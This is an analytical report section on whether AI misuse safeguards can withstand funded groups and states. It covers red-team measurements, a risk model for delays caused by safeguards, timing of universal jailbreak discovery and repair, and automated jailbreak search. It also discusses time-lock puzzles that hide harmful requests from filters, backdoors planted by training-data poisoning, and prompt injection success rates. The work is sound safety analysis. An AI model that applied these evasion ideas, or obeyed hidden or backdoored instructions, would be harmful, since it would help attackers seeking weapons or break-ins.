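Even a perfect score would leave doubt about how many real attackers the developer misses. If it planted 30 independent attackers and caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, using the rule of three at 95% confidence. Real attackers may also hide better than the people the developer hired.

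The same experiment could measure how much privacy protections weaken monitoring. A developer could run it once with 30 days of stored data and once with none, then compare how much of their projects the attackers finished. Anthropic and OpenAI are both redesigning their monitoring for customers who want to keep their data private, but neither has published such a comparison.

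## Whether safeguards can hold against well-resourced attackers

There are no published figures on how often safeguards stop a funded group or a state, so the answer has to come from tests, theory and what attackers have done so far. The answer also depends on what "hold" means.

Developers don't claim that their safeguards will never fail. Anthropic, for example, aims only to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". Google DeepMind's similar goal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". On this view, safeguards hold if they make most attackers give up, run out of money or get caught.

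### Why imperfect safeguards might be enough

Even a small loss of accuracy can ruin a large project that needs many correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons project has 40 steps at which a wrong answer ruins the result, and that the attackers can't recognise a wrong answer. If each answer is right 99% of the time, all 40 are right 67% of the time. If getting round the safeguards lowers accuracy to 95%, the chance that all 40 are right falls to 13%. Jailbreaks often make answers worse, but expert attackers will catch many of the errors, so the lost accuracy hinders the most skilled teams least.

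Laboratory work is another obstacle for attackers. In the 2025 trial with real laboratory tasks, novices with AI models completed the central tasks about as often as novices without them. When experiments fail, people also return to the model with new questions, and each question gives the developer another chance to detect misuse.

### From red-team hours to estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a safety case. It estimates how much harm a model adds, given how long its safeguards delay people. The calculation has five steps:

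1. The red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests each member gets answered in how many hours. Nobody loses an account during this test. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second red team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and return after a ban.
2. Experts estimate the risk without the model: how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
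3. Experts use capability tests to estimate how much faster people would progress with an unrestricted model.
4. The developer adds the time lost to safeguards. If someone with the unrestricted model needs 60 days to make 300 requests, and getting round the safeguards for those requests takes another 90 days, the person reaches the same chance of success after 150 days.
5. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and subtracts the risk without any model.

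The risk in each scenario is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a delay reduces risk. Fifty people a year make an attempt, and anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success:

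| Scenario | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Model with safeguards | 150 | 5 | 0.5 |

The unrestricted model adds 2.4 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.4, so the safeguards remove five sixths of the added risk, and they do this only by making people give up.

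If someone finds a universal jailbreak in two days, the project takes 62 days instead of 150, and nearly all the added risk returns. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. In the red-team test, it retrains after every three successful answers if that comes sooner. It chose three because its experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than that in a day, but ten scientists working in parallel could use far more.

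### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Red-team measurements, which the developer extrapolates |
| Time lost to bans | A separate red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Help from the unrestricted model | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| Number of attempts, persistence, damage, and success without AI | Expert judgement |
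| One month to repair failing safeguards | An arbitrary choice |

Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is ten times too low, so is the estimated risk. The share of the added risk that safeguards remove is more dependable, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out. That share still depends on how long people persist, which is very hard to estimate because few people have tried to make such weapons.

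Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after release. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer that repairs its safeguards within one month would stay below it. They assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, though one that makes the news might. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

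The safety case addresses well-resourced attackers only by assuming that the model doesn't increase the risk they pose. One of its main claims is that the model can raise the risk only by helping novices in one particular way. Anthropic couldn't make that claim about Mythos 5, because it thought the unrestricted model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The model also measures every obstacle by the delay it causes. An extra 90 days may stop a lone novice but hardly matters to a weapons programme planned to last five years, and a group can shorten the delay by hiring more people. To apply the method to a funded group, a developer would have to estimate how likely the group is to get caught and whether getting caught would stop it.

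However, a state with experienced weapons scientists may already have a good chance of success. The model may therefore help it less than it would help a novice, though nobody has measured this.

### The attacker moves second

A developer must deploy its safeguards before attackers respond to them. Attackers can then study the product for as long as they like and use methods that nobody had thought of during testing. The developer can repair the safeguards in response, so whether they hold depends largely on how fast each side works.

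Suppose a group keeps searching for universal jailbreaks, and the developer eventually notices and fixes each one. The share of the time in which the group has a working jailbreak is:

repair time ÷ (search time + repair time)

| Days to find a jailbreak | Days until the developer fixes it | Share of time with access | Days of access in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 50% | 365 |
| 14 | 2 | 12.5% | 91 |
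| 140 | 2 | 1.4% | 10 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that quick repairs can matter as much as strong filters. Even in the last row, a patient group has ten days to ask hundreds of saved-up questions. The safeguards would hinder a group whose experiments keep failing more, because it would often wait months for its next answer.

The time needed to repair a safeguard includes the time it takes to notice the attack. If attackers use a jailbreak sparingly and the developer doesn't notice for six months, they have had six months to use it, even if the fix then takes only an afternoon.

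### When AI does the attacker's work

Zhuo and colleagues argue that computer security has long relied on a shortage of skilled people, because few attackers had enough of them to design a separate attack for every target. AI agents can now do much of that work on thousands of targets at once, so Zhuo and colleagues consider AI-driven cyberattacks inevitable. They want defenders to build their own hacking agents, keep them in closed and audited test environments, and use the findings to train purely defensive agents.

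By September 2026, Astra had found unknown software flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. As recently as February, Zhuo and colleagues had written that AI agents might not routinely discover such flaws.

Software can also search for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got past two leading classifiers for a few hundred dollars each. A funded group that can't hire one of the world's few expert jailbreakers may soon be able to run software that does a similar job.

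Attackers with cheap labour, human or automated, can make more attempts to get past safeguards, which raises their chance of success. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection attacks at about 50% when the attacker gets ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so the figure is weak evidence about whether attackers could get a model's help with a weapon. But the report also describes layered protections collapsing when attackers design prompts to beat each filter in turn, tedious work that is well suited to automation.

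Developers can run the same software before release, without being banned, and see which layer caught each attempt. Attackers have to pay for queries and avoid attention, so automation doesn't clearly favour them on cost. It does increase their advantage from moving second, because they can use next year's models to attack safeguards that a developer trained this year.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

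In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) try to prove that filters must fail, using a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed amount of computation that more computers can't speed up.

In the main proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it in time, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from a harmless one. If the filter blocked both, it would also block ordinary users.

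The proof rests on three conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter is much faster than the model.
- The filter can't see inside the model.

The second condition is realistic, since developers want filters that cost little to run. The third condition excludes Anthropic's probes, which read the model's internal activity and so can use the model's computation on the puzzle. The proof also doesn't cover a slower monitor that checks conversations afterwards.

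The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

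Two further proofs cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, in one case by sharing a secret key. That seems far-fetched for an ordinary criminal but less so for a state, since a few hundred malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden backdoor, according to Help Net Security. Clymer and colleagues dismiss such poisoning because they think nobody able to do it would want to help novices make pathogens, but their reasoning doesn't cover a state that wants the help for itself.

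Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read the model's answers. The limit applies when it is very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Step-by-step help with a known weapon is usually easier to recognise, so the proof matters less for the misuse that developers worry about most.

### Whether the broken conjectures change anything

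These proofs depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, and AI overturned some well-known assumptions of that kind in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The result also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis.

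Ball and colleagues' proofs still hold because they don't use either hypothesis. They assume that certain cryptographic problems have no efficient solution, and the new algorithm is far from efficient in that sense. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, and that it gives nothing new for other famous hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the algorithm still tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

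*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported in December that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The details are secret, and officials see no immediate, widespread threat. The best-known time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, a common encryption method, so anyone who could factor those numbers quickly could skip the puzzle's slow computation. But *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that no AI company has publicly announced a break of RSA. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's published result concerns cryptographic puzzles designed to resist future quantum computers, not the ones in use today.

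If RSA were broken, the main proof would need a different time-lock puzzle. If every such puzzle were broken, defenders would lose one reason to think a perfect filter is impossible, but they still would not have a working filter.

### The argument from Gödel

A second impossibility argument got more attention. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The trade press covered the proof in July, and CybersecAsia summarized it as showing that robustness is "mathematically impossible".

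*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that looks for proofs. He shows that for any checker there is a true statement about some forbidden prompt that the checker can't prove, and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

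The conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter doesn't need to determine the length of the shortest such program to detect a request for bomb-making instructions. It can also block prompts that it can't prove harmful. For example, a system that answers only questions that match one of a thousand approved questions word for word has a finite set of rules, yet no wording will get a forbidden answer out of it.

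That system would be safe but nearly useless as a general assistant. The difficulty is blocking harmful requests while answering an unlimited range of harmless ones, and Vassilev's proof doesn't measure that trade-off. He makes a sounder practical point that developers can't test all the countless ways people can express the same intention.

### Why "no perfect filter" doesn't mean "no useful filter"

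Even a correct impossibility proof would show only that a successful attack exists, not whether anyone could find it, what resources that would take, or how long the attack would work. Vassilev accepts this. His proof includes no method for finding attacks, and he wants developers to keep searching for new ones, update their guardrails and plan for recovery when an attack succeeds. NIST quotes him as aiming for a state "where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

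Whether a developer can reach that point depends on the attacker. If a universal jailbreak costs $200,000 to find, a novice with less than $30,000 can't pay for one, but a group with $5 million can pay for several. Vassilev notes that finding unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state. If AI safeguards became that hard to break, they would stop most people, but states would still break them.

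### "They would use another model anyway"

The argument from marginal risk is that a model should be judged only by the harm it adds to what attackers could already do. Zhang describes this argument as central to many risk analyses but hard to apply because people disagree about the baseline. Anthropic used a version of it in June 2026, when it said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". Some people go further and argue that safeguards on closed models are pointless because attackers can use an open-weight model.

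Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 2% chance of success with textbooks and the web, 5% with the best open-weight model, and 12% with the best closed model without safeguards. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower the group's chance only to 5%, not 2%, because the group could still use the open-weight model. If a later open-weight model gave the group a 12% chance, safeguards on the original closed model would no longer reduce the risk from this group. Safeguards would still matter on a newer closed model that gave the group a 20% chance.

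The argument therefore holds for tasks that open-weight models can already do, and for attackers who have an equally good model of their own, but not for abilities that only the best closed models have. Open-weight models are still months behind, so safeguards on a new closed model can delay an attacker's access to its new abilities by about that long.

The delay's value depends on how people use it. Software makers can use six months to fix the flaws that a new model finds, which makes a later open-weight model that finds the same flaws much less dangerous. In biology, the delay helps only if governments use it for measures such as detecting outbreaks better.

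Attackers' behaviour also counts against the strong form of the argument. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025, although strong open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were available. They evidently thought the closed model was worth the risk of getting caught. Others, including Zhipu and the virologists' platform, switched models when safeguards got in their way. Switching limits what safeguards can achieve, but it may leave the attacker with a weaker model.

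### One success or many

Criminal hackers can profit even when most of their attacks fail. Suppose one attacks 10,000 companies, each attempt costs $10, and each successful break-in earns $50,000. At a success rate of 0.1%, ten attacks succeed and the hacker makes $400,000 after costs. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.02%, only two succeed and the profit is zero. Safeguards could therefore make these attacks unprofitable without blocking all of them. Repeated attempts also give monitors more chances to detect the hacker.

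Someone planning a pandemic may need only one success. If 20 groups each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one does is 18%. Halving each group's chance lowers that to about 10%, a large improvement but still an intolerable risk if the result could kill millions. A safeguard failure rate that would be excellent against hacking could therefore be far too high against biological attacks. But biological projects are slow and involve difficult physical work, which gives the developer more time to react.

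The distinction isn't perfect. A single attack on a power grid could do enormous damage, and a state that wants one particular target won't give up just because the average attack loses money.

### Four kinds of attacker

In biology, the public evidence supports these judgements:

| Attacker | What the evidence supports | How strong it is | What nobody has publicly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | The best-protected models would probably stop most | Moderate. Mid-2025 models gave little measurable help in a laboratory, and skilled testers needed many hours to break newer classifiers | Laboratory help from the models of late 2026 |
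| Skilled individual | Safeguards hinder work on the subjects they cover | Weak. Classifiers blocked some specialists, while others worked on toxins largely unimpeded | How much a model helps an expert in the laboratory |
| Funded group | Safeguards would cause delay and some risk of detection | Weak. No test has matched such a group's people, money and time | A project lasting months, across many accounts and models |
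| State | Safeguards on the product probably wouldn't decide the outcome | Moderate on whether a state could get access, weak on how much AI would add | Theft of a model's weights, and the benefit to an existing weapons programme |

The evidence on hacking is better, because attackers have left records:

| Attacker | What the evidence supports | How strong it is | What nobody has publicly tested |
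|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | The best-protected models would stop most, but other capable models are cheap to break | Moderate. Several tests agree | How often blocked novices switch to another model |
| Skilled individual | One person can do serious damage with a less protected model | Strong. An activist breached at least 14 targets in 2026 | A long campaign against the strongest safeguards |
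| Funded group | It could probably get some help even from the best-protected models | Moderate. UK government experts got Fable 5 to complete parts of longer tasks in about two days | How much further months of work would get |
| State | It can use a closed model until the developer notices, then switch to another | Moderate. State-sponsored hackers broke into several organisations with Claude's help in 2025 | The same campaign against the safeguards of late 2026 |

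The judgement about novices is the best supported, but it applies only to the best-protected models, and in biology it relies partly on a laboratory trial of older models.

AI has already narrowed the gap between skilled individuals and funded groups in hacking. The gap remains wider in biology because a chatbot can't supply a laboratory, hands-on skill or a second opinion from someone who has done the experiment.

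Nobody has reported a well-funded group making a biological weapon with a released model, but this is weak evidence of safety. Few groups may have tried, and the models that might help them most are only months old. The tests don't provide strong evidence either, because the UK institute's experts had only days to test Fable 5. A larger team with far more time would probably get further, unless the developer detected it and blocked its access.

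States are the hardest attackers to judge, partly because they differ so much. One with leading AI companies can train a model without any safeguards, while a poorer one may depend on open-weight models or on breaking into a closed one. Capability tests offer little reassurance. Zhang notes that in February 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Stopping a state therefore depends heavily on protections outside the product: security for the model's files, intelligence work, and defences that limit the damage when an attack succeeds.
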